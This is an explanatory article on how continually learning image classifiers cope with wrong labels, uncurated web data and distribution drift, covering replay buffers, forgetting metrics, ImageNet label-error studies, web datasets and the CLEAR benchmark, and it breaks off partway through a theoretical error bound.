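# Robustness of continually learning systems to noisy, uncurated and drifting training data

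## What does it mean to learn continually from noisy, changing data?

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive over time, with limited or no access to earlier data. In most machine learning, engineers instead collect and clean a dataset, train a model on it in many passes, and then stop. *Noise-Tolerant Coreset-Based Class Incremental Continual Learning* (Mucllari, Raghavan and Daniels, 2025) lists systems for which this is not enough, including vehicles that encounter unfamiliar weather and medical imaging systems that encounter new diseases.

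A neural network might have to name the objects seen by a camera that someone wears around a city for months. The network is a model whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from labels that people supply. It learns cars and trucks first, then umbrellas, awnings and fire hydrants as the wearer walks past them.

*Wanderlust* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of this kind, built from video that one graduate student recorded over nine months. It contains about 17.5 hours of labelled video covering 105 categories of outdoor object. Some objects recur daily, others disappear for days, and new categories keep appearing, though more and more slowly. Two annotators worked on every frame. Video from a commercial camera would rarely be labelled so carefully, and some of the labels would be wrong. The lens would also get dirty,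 and the city would change over time.

### Tasks and their boundaries

Researchers usually divide a stream into *tasks*, stretches of data treated as one unit. In the tidiest version the boundaries are *disjoint*, meaning that each task brings its own classes and no class returns. The camera would see only vehicles in January and only street furniture in February. If the model must then choose among all the classes so far without being told which task an image comes from, the setting is *class-incremental*. Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, found that this was the most common setting among the 81 methods they reviewed.

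A more realistic setup has *blurry* task boundaries, where tasks share classes but in different proportions. *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (Bang, Koh and colleagues, 2022) makes each class a major class in one task and a minor class in the others. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) uses a simpler method, keeping 90% of each task's examples and taking the other 10% from the remaining tasks. In both cases, the experimenters still set the boundaries. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that in most deployments the boundaries are hidden, and that standard methods then degrade unless an extra mechanism detects the change.

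The number of times a model can train on each example also matters. *Online* continual learning allows one pass over the data as it arrives, while *offline* continual learning allows many passes over a task's data before the next task begins. Bang and colleagues point out that many defences against wrong labels rely on the offline setting and plenty of data.

### Forgetting and its remedies

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its error on the current data. Those parameters also hold what the network learned earlier. If a network that has learned to recognise trucks is then trained only on pictures of awnings, an adjustment can ruin its recognition of trucks without raising the training error. The resulting loss of performance on earlier data is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

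Remedies fall into three families. *Replay* keeps a small buffer of past examples and mixes them into later training. Let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction for an input $x$ lies from the label $y$. Millunzi, in *Learning under Noise and Compositionality*, a doctoral thesis, writes the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{current task}}[\ell] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[\ell],$$

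where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the past. *Regularisation* can do without stored examples. Its second term is a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}})$ for moving the parameters $\theta$ away from their old values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method of this kind, makes the penalty steeper for parameters that mattered more to earlier tasks. The remaining family *adds parameters*. A progressive neural network, for instance, freezes what it has and grows a new column for each task, so its size increases with every task. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) sorts the methods for language and image generators into the same families.

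Replay is the most common approach, at least in online learning, where Bidaki and colleagues found it in 62 of the 81 methods they reviewed. Wang and colleagues' results on the wearable-camera recording show why. They scored detectors from 0 to 100 on finding and naming objects at the end of the stream. Plain training on each new batch reached 12.5 and EWC reached 12.6. Replay with only five stored images per category reached 21.9, the best score among the continual methods but less than half the 49.5 reached by retraining on the whole recording.

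A buffer of past examples does not eliminate forgetting. *Gradient based sample selection* tested its 90/10 recipe on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 500 randomly selected examples in the buffer, the model ended with 78.8% accuracy on the last of five tasks, 9.9% on the third and 0% on the first.

*Reservoir sampling* is the most widely used rule for filling a buffer of $B$ places. Once the buffer is full, the rule stores the $n$-th example to arrive with probability $B/n$, replacing a stored example picked at random. Every example so far then has the same chance, $B/n$, of being in the buffer, however long the stream is. The choice doesn't depend on whether labels are correct, so if 20% of the stream's labels are wrong, the buffer's *purity*, the share of stored examples with correct labels, will be about 80%.

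### Wrong labels and degraded inputs

*Label noise* means wrong labels in the training data, and the noise rate is the share of examples that carry one. The usual description is a *noise transition matrix*, a table whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ has the label $j$. For a camera that knows three classes it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| True class | Label "car" | Label "truck" | Label "bicycle" |
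|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Bicycle | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal gives the probability that a label is correct. If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate is (0.25 + 0.31 + 0.04)/3, or 20%. This noise is *asymmetric* because the errors favour particular classes. *Symmetric* noise at the same rate would put 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.10 everywhere else, making each wrong label equally likely.

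The invented numbers are plausible. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. The workers confused trucks and automobiles about 25 to 30% of the time and leaned towards "automobile". A single worker's label was wrong for about 18% of the images, and a majority vote among three reduced that to 9%.

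Wei and colleagues also found that human labelling errors depend on the picture as well as the class, so one matrix cannot describe them. Under such *instance-dependent* noise, each image in effect has its own matrix. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is mislabelled more often than a clear one. For the camera, an example would be a truck half hidden behind a van. Errors may therefore be concentrated in the difficult images from which a model has most to learn.

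In the kinds of noise described so far, the correct label is always one of the classes the learner knows. *Open-set noise* covers examples that belong to none of the classes the learner currently knows but carry one of their labels. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) gives the example of a zoo map in a collection of "cat" and "jasmine" pictures. In continual learning, open-set noise can become ordinary label noise as new classes are added. For example, a picture of an electric scooter labelled "bicycle" is open-set noise in March if the learner has no "scooter" class, but becomes an ordinary labelling mistake if that class is added by June.

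Open-set images, which belong to none of the listed classes, may do less harm than images of listed classes with the wrong labels. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) studied one-off training and replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with open-set images under random labels. A model trained on this mixture reached 95.1% accuracy, while retraining without the open-set images gave 91.0%. They attribute the drop to the smaller training set and the loss of real images that still helped the network learn general visual features. A continual learner might fare worse, since each open-set image would also take up space in a small buffer.

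*Input noise* is degradation of the example itself, such as motion blur or corruption from a failing sensor, whether or not the label is right. Mucllari and colleagues model it as something added to the image, $\tilde{x} = x + e$, and note that sensors degrade unevenly, so clean and damaged images arrive mixed. They call it "instance noise", which is easy to confuse with instance-dependent label noise. A blurred image with the correct label has only input noise, though blurred images are often mislabeled too.

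### Three things that can drift

*Drift* is change over time in the inputs, in the class frequencies or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) sets out all three with their usual notation:

| What changes | Notation | On the camera | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $p(x)$ | Snow covers the streets | Covariate shift, virtual drift |
| Class frequencies | $p(y)$ | A new depot fills the road with trucks | Label shift, prior shift |
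| Correct answers | $p(y \mid x)$ | The city reclassifies electric scooters as mopeds | Real concept drift |

*CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of snow, which can change how a car looks but not what counts as a car. It also distinguishes types of drift by how they unfold over time. Conditions can change suddenly, change in small steps, or alternate between old and new during a transition. Old conditions can also return, as winter does.

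Real cases of drift rarely fit neatly into one category. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives card fraud as an example of mixed drift, classifying holiday spending as a change in the correct answers and fraudsters' new tactics as a change in the inputs, though the reverse could also be defended.

A shift in class frequencies is the easiest kind of change to misread. If an unchanging model recognises 95% of cars and 60% of trucks, its accuracy is 88% on a street with four cars to every truck. With four trucks to every car, its accuracy is 67%, although the model is no worse at recognising either class. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that drift detectors which monitor the error rate can raise an alarm when only the class balance has changed.

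A change in class balance can also change the noise rate, even if the annotators are exactly as careful as before. If the matrix above stays the same but the stream becomes 60% trucks, 20% cars and 20% bicycles, the noise rate rises from 20% to about 24%. The share of images labeled "car" that actually show a car falls from 70% to 45%.

### A changing world or changing noise

Now suppose that the labels begin to contradict the camera's predictions in 25% of cases, up from 10%. This increase could come from drift or from noise, which call for opposite responses. If the world has drifted, perhaps because the city has reclassified scooters, the model should learn from the new labels. If the labels have become noisier, perhaps because the company has hired cheaper annotators, the model's old answers are still right and it should trust the data less.

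*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) distinguishes volatility, which is change in the environment, from stochasticity, which is noise in the observations. It compares simulated agents that must infer both from a stream of observations. One agent keeps a fixed estimate of the observation noise, so it attributes nearly all the variation to change in its environment. As a result, it learns faster as the observations get noisier, when it should learn more slowly.

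Work on drift detection tends to treat noise as something to ignore. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) holds that noise requires no adaptation, and *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) holds that detectors must ignore it. That seems right for the model's predictions but too strong as a general rule, because if the noise level varies, the learner should change how heavily it weighs each new label. Consistency can help distinguish noise from a real change in what the labels mean, since new labels agree with one another after a reclassification, while careless annotators make inconsistent errors. But consistency is not a reliable sign when noise is asymmetric, because annotators who regularly label trucks as cars produce data that looks much like the result of a new definition of "car".

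### Noise tolerance in the lifelong-learning literature

Some authors use "noise" for a different problem. *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines* (Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, 2022) lists noise tolerance among six key features of lifelong learning. There the term chiefly means coping with data that differs from the training data because the environment or the sensors vary. The paper's example is a robot arm that learns a job without distractions and then does it among irrelevant objects.

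Learning despite errors in the training data is a separate ability. A network might recognise vehicles in a blizzard and still call half the trucks cars because they were labelled that way in training. Kudithipudi and colleagues come closer to this problem when they discuss resources and call a continual supply of clean training data impractical. They also describe synapses in which a spurious signal leaves only a temporary change, while strong signals leave a lasting one if they recur. This mechanism would give limited protection to a learner with a replay buffer, because replaying stored examples repeats their wrong labels too.

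### Average accuracy and forgetting

Two numbers summarise most experiments. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, measured on test data with correct labels. After $T$ tasks, *average accuracy* is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j},$$

and *forgetting* is the mean drop from the best earlier accuracy on each old task to the final one:

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i<T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\Big).$$

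Suppose the camera learns three tasks, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | Vehicles | Street furniture | Shop fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 70 | 88 | – |
| After task 3 | 55 | 72 | 86 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (55 + 72 + 86)/3 = 71%. Accuracy fell from its best by 35 points on vehicles and 16 on street furniture, so average forgetting is (35 + 16)/2 = 25.5 points. Shop fronts are excluded because no task was learned after them.

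The formula for forgetting follows Bidaki and colleagues, and its value can be negative if later training improves performance on old tasks. Millunzi includes the final accuracy when selecting the best accuracy, so that version is never negative. Neither version should be used alone, since a model that never learned to recognise trucks would show no forgetting on that task.

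## How does raw data differ from a curated benchmark such as ImageNet?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers have used to train and compare models since 2009. It is the standard example of curated data, meaning data that people or filters have selected, checked and balanced before training. Data straight from a wearable camera or a web crawler has had none of this preparation, so the steps ImageNet's builders took are a fair guide to the problems a continual learner faces when it trains on raw data.

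### Search, vote, select

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, started from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English nouns into concepts and arranges them in a tree. They sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines, in English and four other languages. They estimated that only about 10% of the results would be accurate, so they collected over 10,000 candidates per concept, after removing duplicates, for a target of 500 to 1,000 clean images.

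Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then compared the candidate images with a definition of the concept and marked the ones that showed it. The number of votes per image varied. At least ten people voted on an initial sample for each concept, and Deng and colleagues used those votes to calculate how reliable any given tally was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so candidate images of Burmese cats needed more votes.

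*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query used to find each ImageNet image had already fixed its label, and workers could only accept or reject that label.

Most papers use a 1,000-class subset of ImageNet made for an annual competition. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers chose classes so that none contains another, and dropped obscure concepts and some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". The training set has 1.28 million images, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class.

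ImageNet's voting removes most wrong labels and off-topic pictures, and its selection keeps the classes close to equal in size. Class sizes vary much more without that selection. *WebVision Database* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset built by searching Google and Flickr for the same 1,000 classes and keeping the results, in which classes range from 300 images to more than 10,000.

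Curation also removes the order in which data naturally arrives. A camera may record the same truck for ten seconds and then no truck for an hour, so consecutive examples are often nearly identical. ImageNet's photographs come from unrelated people and places, and standard training shuffles them, so each batch is a random sample of the dataset. Researchers who split such a dataset into a sequence of tasks restore some order, but usually only between tasks.

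### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

Deng and colleagues had independent people check ImageNet images from 80 concepts and reported that 99.7% were labeled correctly. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 test images, also 99.7% correct. Later counts of errors are much higher.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained model to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as doubtful, and showed each one to five workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five endorsed it, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the set. They call this a lower bound because nobody checked the other 44,560 images. The count may be slightly too high for a lower bound, though, because in 597 of the 2,916 cases most workers saw both the labelled object and the model's alternative.

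*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) is the most thorough recheck of ImageNet's labels so far. Seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set, using models to find objects they might have missed, and rewrote class definitions that did not match the images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This includes the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes (open-set noise) and the roughly 8% that show a different class from the one on the label. A third of all the images show several classes, so even a correct label for them is incomplete.

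The label error rates of 0.3% and 12% differ partly because repeated votes remove careless mistakes but leave the mistakes that every voter shares. For example, one ImageNet picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake. The two look so similar that five more untrained voters would not have corrected the label. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier check, made with ecologists, of 269 classes that were mostly wild animals. That check also found that 12% of labels were wrong, and in some classes more than 90% were.

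The higher counts all come from the validation images. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set, which may be better or worse. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists duplicates, overlapping classes and a shift between training and validation images among the remaining faults. Still, an experimenter who adds 20% artificial label noise to ImageNet is probably adding it to a fair amount of existing noise.

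### Noise rates of web datasets

Three web-collected datasets often appear in work on label noise. One is Li and colleagues' WebVision, and *CleanNet* (2017) gives label-noise estimates for the other two, Food-101N and Clothing1M. The last column of the table shows the human checking that accompanies each dataset, and the estimates for Food-101N and Clothing1M are probably based on that checking.

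| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision | 2.4 million images, ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 20% or 34% | Three workers judged each of 200,000 images |
| Food-101N | Food photographs | 20% | People marked 60,000 labels as right or wrong |
| Clothing1M | 1 million images, 14 kinds of clothing | 38% | Some images also have a label from a human annotator, for comparison |

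The estimated share of wrong labels in WebVision depends on how many of the three workers who checked each image must accept its label. About 20% of the sampled images got no votes, and surveys such as *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) repeat this rate. Only 66% got at least two votes, so a majority rule gives a rate of 34%, which includes the one image in seven that got a single vote.

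Label accuracy also varies widely between classes, which an average doesn't show. In WebVision, 199 of 200 sampled tractor images were labelled correctly, compared with only 24 of 200 for the class "lighter", probably because "light" was one of the search terms. For a continual learner whose tasks introduce new classes, the noise rate would therefore change sharply from one task to the next even if the collection method stayed the same.

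These rates are well below the 90% that Deng and colleagues expected from a web search. They went further down the search results, to collect 10,000 candidates per concept, and search engines may have improved since then. Any improvement comes partly from curation, because "uncurated" search results have often been filtered with the help of human labels. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a dataset of 1.45 million pictures taken only from Flickr, on the grounds that Google and other image search engines use models trained on cleanly labelled examples.

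### What is curation worth?

In 2017, Li and colleagues made an early comparison of ImageNet and WebVision in one-off training, using AlexNet, which was already an old network. On ImageNet's validation images, it scored 56.8% when trained on ImageNet and 47.6% when trained on WebVision. On WebVision's validation images, it scored 52.6% when trained on ImageNet and 57.0% when trained on WebVision. Each training set gave the higher score on its own validation images, so a test on ImageNet alone would overstate the benefit of its curation.

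They also compared training sets of equal size from WebVision and ImageNet, testing on WebVision's validation images. With 1.28 million training images each, WebVision scored 55.1% and ImageNet 52.6%. With 128,000 each, WebVision scored lower than ImageNet, even though the test images came from WebVision. Only a large enough training set seemed to make up for the noise.

*From Categories to Classifiers* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) studies name-only continual learning, in which the learner gets the names of new classes but no labelled examples. It sends each name to four search engines, adding a word if the name is ambiguous ("snapdragon" alone can bring up computer chips), and trains on whatever they return, using the query as the label.

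The first experiments used one-off training on five datasets of similar-looking things, such as aircraft models and bird species. A frozen, pre-trained network turned each picture into a list of features, and a small three-layer classifier learned from those. The table gives the classifier's test accuracy in per cent.

| | Hand-labelled set | Web, top 10 per engine | Web, top 20 per engine | Web, everything | Size of full web set |
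|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 46.0 | 32.2 | 37.4 | 65.5 | 48× |
| Flowers | 80.3 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 155× |
| Pets | 89.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 15× |
| Cars | 57.6 | 39.8 | 49.5 | 66.8 | 23× |
| Birds | 47.7 | 36.4 | 42.3 | 53.7 | 13× |

The full set of downloadable web images gave results 3 to 19 points higher than the curated data. When the whole network was retrained, the web images kept a large lead only on aircraft, and the two sources were within two points of each other on the other four datasets.

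Training on web images gave lower accuracy than training on a roughly equal number of hand-labelled images. Prabhu and colleagues put the gap at 10 to 20 points, though their detailed results range from about 2 to 22 points, depending on the dataset, the classifier and the cut-off. The clearest case is flowers, where the hand-labelled set has only about ten pictures per class. Taking the top 10 results from each of four search engines gave up to four times as many pictures, but accuracy was still 14 points lower.

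The average web image teaches a model less than a hand-picked one, but web images are nearly free, so a model can train on enough of them to do better. Even the top 50 images from each search engine were enough to match or beat the hand-picked data on every dataset except flowers.

Prabhu and colleagues think the shortfall is mostly not due to wrong labels, and blame a mismatch between web pictures and the test pictures instead. They removed duplicates and pictures that looked unlike the rest of their class, which shrank four of the datasets by 25% to 43%, and they report that performance was unaffected. This would fit with de Santana and Cordeiro's finding that off-topic images can do little harm in one-off training.

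For cars, by contrast, cleaning raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%, and using only the top 200 results per search engine (70.3%) beat using all of them. The filter would also have missed photographs of the wrong car model, since they look much like the rest of the class. The experiment shows that junk and duplicates matter little when there is plenty of data, but it provides less evidence about the asymmetric noise that comes from confusing similar classes.

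In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied the method of curation while keeping the training set roughly the same size. They assembled five alternatives to ImageNet, each with the same classes and 0.8 to 1.2 million images, and trained identical networks on them from scratch, again in one-off training. The last column gives the average score after further training on eleven other tasks.

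| Training images | ImageNet validation accuracy | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.9 | 41.2 |
| Web images that resemble ImageNet's | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Web images that match the class names | 55.7 | 39.1 |
| OpenImages, with human labels but no balancing | 42.3 | 44.1 |
| Generated from ImageNet's images | 25.2 | 39.2 |
| Generated from the class names | 23.7 | 35.9 |

On ImageNet's own test, every alternative did much worse than ImageNet, which agrees with what Prabhu and colleagues found at equal dataset sizes. On the other tasks the differences were very small, and OpenImages did best. Curation seems to matter most when the test has the same classes and the same kind of picture as the curated data.

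Models trained on OpenImages scored poorly on ImageNet's test even though people had checked the OpenImages labels. The problem was class imbalance, as nearly three quarters of the classes had fewer than 500 images. Feuer and colleagues then trained on mixtures of the two datasets. One mixture took 53% of its images from OpenImages but had at least 500 images in every class. Models trained on it scored 69.2%, compared with 74.5% for ImageNet alone and 30.0% for OpenImages alone in the same series. The ImageNet images in the mixture must account for some of the improvement, but a few hundred more examples of each rare class appear to have helped a great deal. A system that learns by searching the web can look for these extra examples, while one that learns from a camera has to wait for them to appear.

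Curation has become cheaper. Volkov and colleagues cite a test on difficult images where GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and pictures, disagreed with their trained annotators. The annotators changed their answers in about half of those cases and were right in the other half. Volkov and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a model alone now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. They relabelled only test images, so they did not measure how much training on the better labels would improve a model.

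### CLEAR and natural drift

The comparisons so far treat the web as a fixed collection of images. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) wanted a stream whose content changes over time without an experimenter designing the changes. Earlier benchmarks created abrupt changes by scrambling pixels or splitting a finished dataset into groups of classes.

"The CLEAR Benchmark" uses 7.8 million photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, sorted by upload date into eleven periods. It covers ten subjects whose appearance changes over the years, including cameras, laptops, dresses and cosplay. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, ranked the roughly 700,000 images in each period, and the top 0.1% for each subject were kept. About 20% of those were wrong, so at least three paid workers checked every image. The final dataset has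 eleven classes, the ten subjects plus one of background pictures, with 300 labelled images per class in every period except the earliest, which has no labels.

CLEAR is therefore raw in only one respect. Its inputs drift naturally, but its labels are checked and its classes are exactly balanced.

Lin and colleagues also changed the test. The usual practice is to split each period's images at random into a training part and a test part, so the model faces pictures from the same months it learned from. A deployed model faces next year's pictures. They therefore train on one period and test on the following one, which afterwards becomes training data. If $a_{i,j}$ is again the accuracy on period $j$ after training on period $i$, the score over $N$ periods is

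$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} a_{i,i+1}.$$

With the usual train-test split, a standard replay method scored 77.3% on the current period and 75.6% on the next. The drop from one period to the next is small, but it accumulates. One model trained on the first period scored 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth. Testing on the next period instead lets every labelled image serve for both testing and training, which raised the replay method's accuracy on the next period to 78.1%. This protocol leaves no unseen old images, so it cannot measure forgetting.

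A network was pre-trained without labels on the 700,000 images from the earliest period and then frozen. A single layer trained on top of it, using only a replay buffer filled by reservoir sampling, reached 89.4% accuracy on the next period. The best fully supervised continual-learning method, which started from scratch, reached 78.8%. Making the buffer favour recent images raised the pre-trained network's accuracy to 91.1%.

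The comparison is slightly uneven because the pre-trained network was a ResNet-50 and the others were the smaller ResNet-18. With pre-trained features, the choice of continual-learning method hardly mattered. All but one of the nine variants scored between 89.4% and 91.4%.

### Web images in a continual stream

Prabhu and colleagues later used CLEAR's ten subjects in the continual part of their name-only study, together with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and PACS, a dataset that moves from photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches. Like Lin and colleagues, they trained a single layer on frozen features. This time web images gave lower scores than hand-labelled images on all three datasets, with 65.3% against 70.0% on CLEAR, 38.7% against 43.2% on CIFAR-100 and 80.8% against 82.8% on PACS.

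They explain the reversal by noting that the web sets were now only two or three times as large as the hand-labelled ones and that a fixed computing budget limited training on both. The second explanation looks weak, because quadrupling the budget raised accuracy for both sources but widened the gaps to about 10 points on CLEAR, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on PACS.

Some of the gap on CLEAR comes from CLEAR's curated images. The web-trained model recognised only 19.5% of the buses, because CLEAR's bus pictures mostly show the inside of a bus and a web search mostly returns the outside. With ten classes, one such failure can lower average accuracy by up to 8 points. Checking labels does not prevent this, since "bus" is a correct label for a picture of bus seats.

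Labelling 30,000 images for CLEAR cost $4,500 and took more than a day, whereas the web version took about 25 minutes from search to trained classifier. For a shop that adds products every week, the saving in money and time may be worth the loss of a few points.

The advantage of having more web images depends on storage, however. Prabhu and colleagues put no limit on how many past images the learner could keep, and they say that their method is not yet equipped for online continual learning. A replay buffer with 500 places holds only 500 examples, however many the web can supply. For what a learner with such a buffer remembers of old tasks, the relevant comparison is probably the one between datasets of equal size, in which the web images did worse.

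## Why do wrong labels make a continual learner forget faster?

A neural network can learn what trucks look like, but it can also memorise each picture's label, even when the label is wrong. *Schematic Memory Persistence and Transience for Efficient and Robust Continual Learning* (Gao, Ascoli and Zhao, 2021) argues that deep networks are especially vulnerable to corrupted data because they can fit wrong labels. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on one-off training in which networks fitted the correct labels first and memorised the wrong ones later.

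Networks probably learn correct labels before wrong ones because correct labels agree with one another. Thousands of trucks labelled "truck" push the parameters in much the same direction, while a truck labelled "bicycle" is an exception that the network has to learn separately, usually over several passes. A learner that trains on each example once should therefore memorise few wrong labels. Replay removes this protection because it trains the network on the same few examples repeatedly.

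### How replay rehearses errors

Suppose a stream contains 50,000 images, 40% of them with wrong labels, and the learner fills a 500-slot buffer by reservoir sampling. About 200 of the stored labels will be wrong. If each training step uses 10 new images and 10 from the buffer, the stream takes 5,000 steps. The learner replays each buffer slot about 100 times, but trains on each image in the stream only once as new data.

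The noise rate is 40% among both the new and the replayed images, but the replayed errors come from far fewer images. The stream supplies 20,000 wrong labels on 20,000 different images, and their effects largely cancel out if the noise is symmetric. Replay also supplies about 20,000 wrong labels, but on only about 1,100 images, because reservoir sampling admits only some 2,800 images to the buffer over the whole stream. An image that enters early and stays to the end is replayed nearly 100 times, which gives the network many chances to memorise its label.

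Wrong labels in the buffer reduce accuracy most on old tasks. Suppose the stream consists of five tasks of 10,000 images, each with its own classes. During the first task, new examples counteract the errors in the buffer. Once the task ends, only the buffer supplies examples of those classes. By the end of the stream, it holds about 100 images from the first task, around 40 of them with wrong labels. As the network fits these 100 images, it gradually loses what it learned from the original 10,000.

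*Alternate replay*, which periodically stops training on the buffer, relies on a related effect. According to *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024), loss is likely to rise faster on mislabelled examples than on correctly labelled ones during these pauses. This suggests that the network remembers many wrong labels only because replay repeats them, whereas the rest of what it has learned also reinforces the correct labels.

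Choosing the replayed examples more cleverly can make matters worse. Some methods favour the stored examples that the next update would damage most. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, write the expected damage to a stored example $z_i$ as

$$\delta_i = \ell(z_i;\theta-\eta g)-\ell(z_i;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current parameters and $-\eta g$ for the change that the new data would make to them. They point out that a rising loss on a wrong label can be mistaken for forgetting.

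For example, suppose a stored image of a truck is wrongly labeled "car". Before an update, the network gives "car" a probability of 60% and "truck" 35%. Afterwards, it gives them 40% and 55%. The network has improved, but its loss on the stored label (minus the logarithm of that label's probability) has risen from 0.51 to 0.92. The method therefore replays the wrong label more often.

Kim and colleagues' results partly support this argument. A method of this kind scored two or three points lower than random replay on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise and on WebVision, but about the same or slightly better on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

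### Kim and colleagues' diagnostic experiment

Kim and colleagues studied how noise affects forgetting in two streams, one made from MNIST and the other from CIFAR-10. Each stream had five tasks of two classes each. The learner saw the data once and replayed examples from a buffer filled by reservoir sampling. They varied the rate of symmetric noise from 0% to 60% and measured accuracy on the first task after each task.

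Accuracy on the first task fell more sharply as label noise increased. On CIFAR-10, they report that noise greatly sped up forgetting, regardless of the amount. These results appear only as curves, without exact figures.

In the main experiments, label noise lowered the sequential learner's accuracy more than the conventional learner's. As the noise on MNIST rose from 20% to 60%, the final accuracy of the conventional learner, trained in one go, fell from 94.5% to 79.8%, while that of the sequential learner, trained with replay, fell from 58.6% to 27.2%.

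Kim and colleagues "speculate" that the corrupted buffer is a critical part of the problem. The diagnostic experiment can't confirm this, because the stream and the buffer were equally noisy. A comparison between two versions of their method is more informative. Both took labels only from the buffer, but one filtered out suspect examples first. With 60% noise on MNIST, filtering raised final accuracy from 43.0% to 84.8%. Errors in the buffer are therefore enough to do serious damage, at least when the learner has no other source of labels.

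In 2021, Kim and colleagues described their paper as the first on continual learning with noisy labels, and Gao and colleagues said they were the first to study robust continual learning.

### What a theorem can say about the causes

Luo, Chen and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Streaming Noisy Data with Distribution Shift*, derive an upper limit on a continual learner's error. The error here is the expected loss, measured with correct labels, over everything the stream has contained up to time $t$. With high probability,

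$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{error}\;\le\;&\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{buffer}}\Big(\frac{1-\alpha_t}{M}+\alpha_t q_i\Big)\beta_i\ell_i\;+\;\alpha_t\!\!\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new data}}\!\! q_j\beta_j\ell_j\\
&+\;\alpha_t\sum_k \bar q_k\,\text{disc}_k\;+\;(1-\alpha_t)\,\text{Gap}\;+\;O(1).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $M$ is the number of stored examples and $\alpha_t$ is the newest data's share of the whole, which is $1/t$ if every period counts equally. The learner can choose how much each example contributes to learning the newest data by setting the weights $q$, which are positive and sum to 1. The stored examples form clusters, and $\bar q_k$ is the total weight of cluster $k$.

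| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First sum | Loss on stored examples, which represent the past and also help with the newest data |
| Second sum | Loss on the newest examples |
| $\text{disc}_k$ | Distribution shift: the most that any one model's average loss could differ between cluster $k$ and the newest data |
| $\text{Gap}$ | Selection bias: how far the model's average loss on the buffer, with its labels corrected, differs from its expected loss on all earlier data |
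| $O(1)$ | Approximation error, a constant that the theorem does not specify |

Label noise has no term of its own. It enters through $\beta$, the *density ratio*, which multiplies the loss on each example:

$$\beta(x,\tilde y)=\frac{P(\text{the correct label is }\tilde y\mid x)}{P(\text{the given label is }\tilde y\mid x)}.$$

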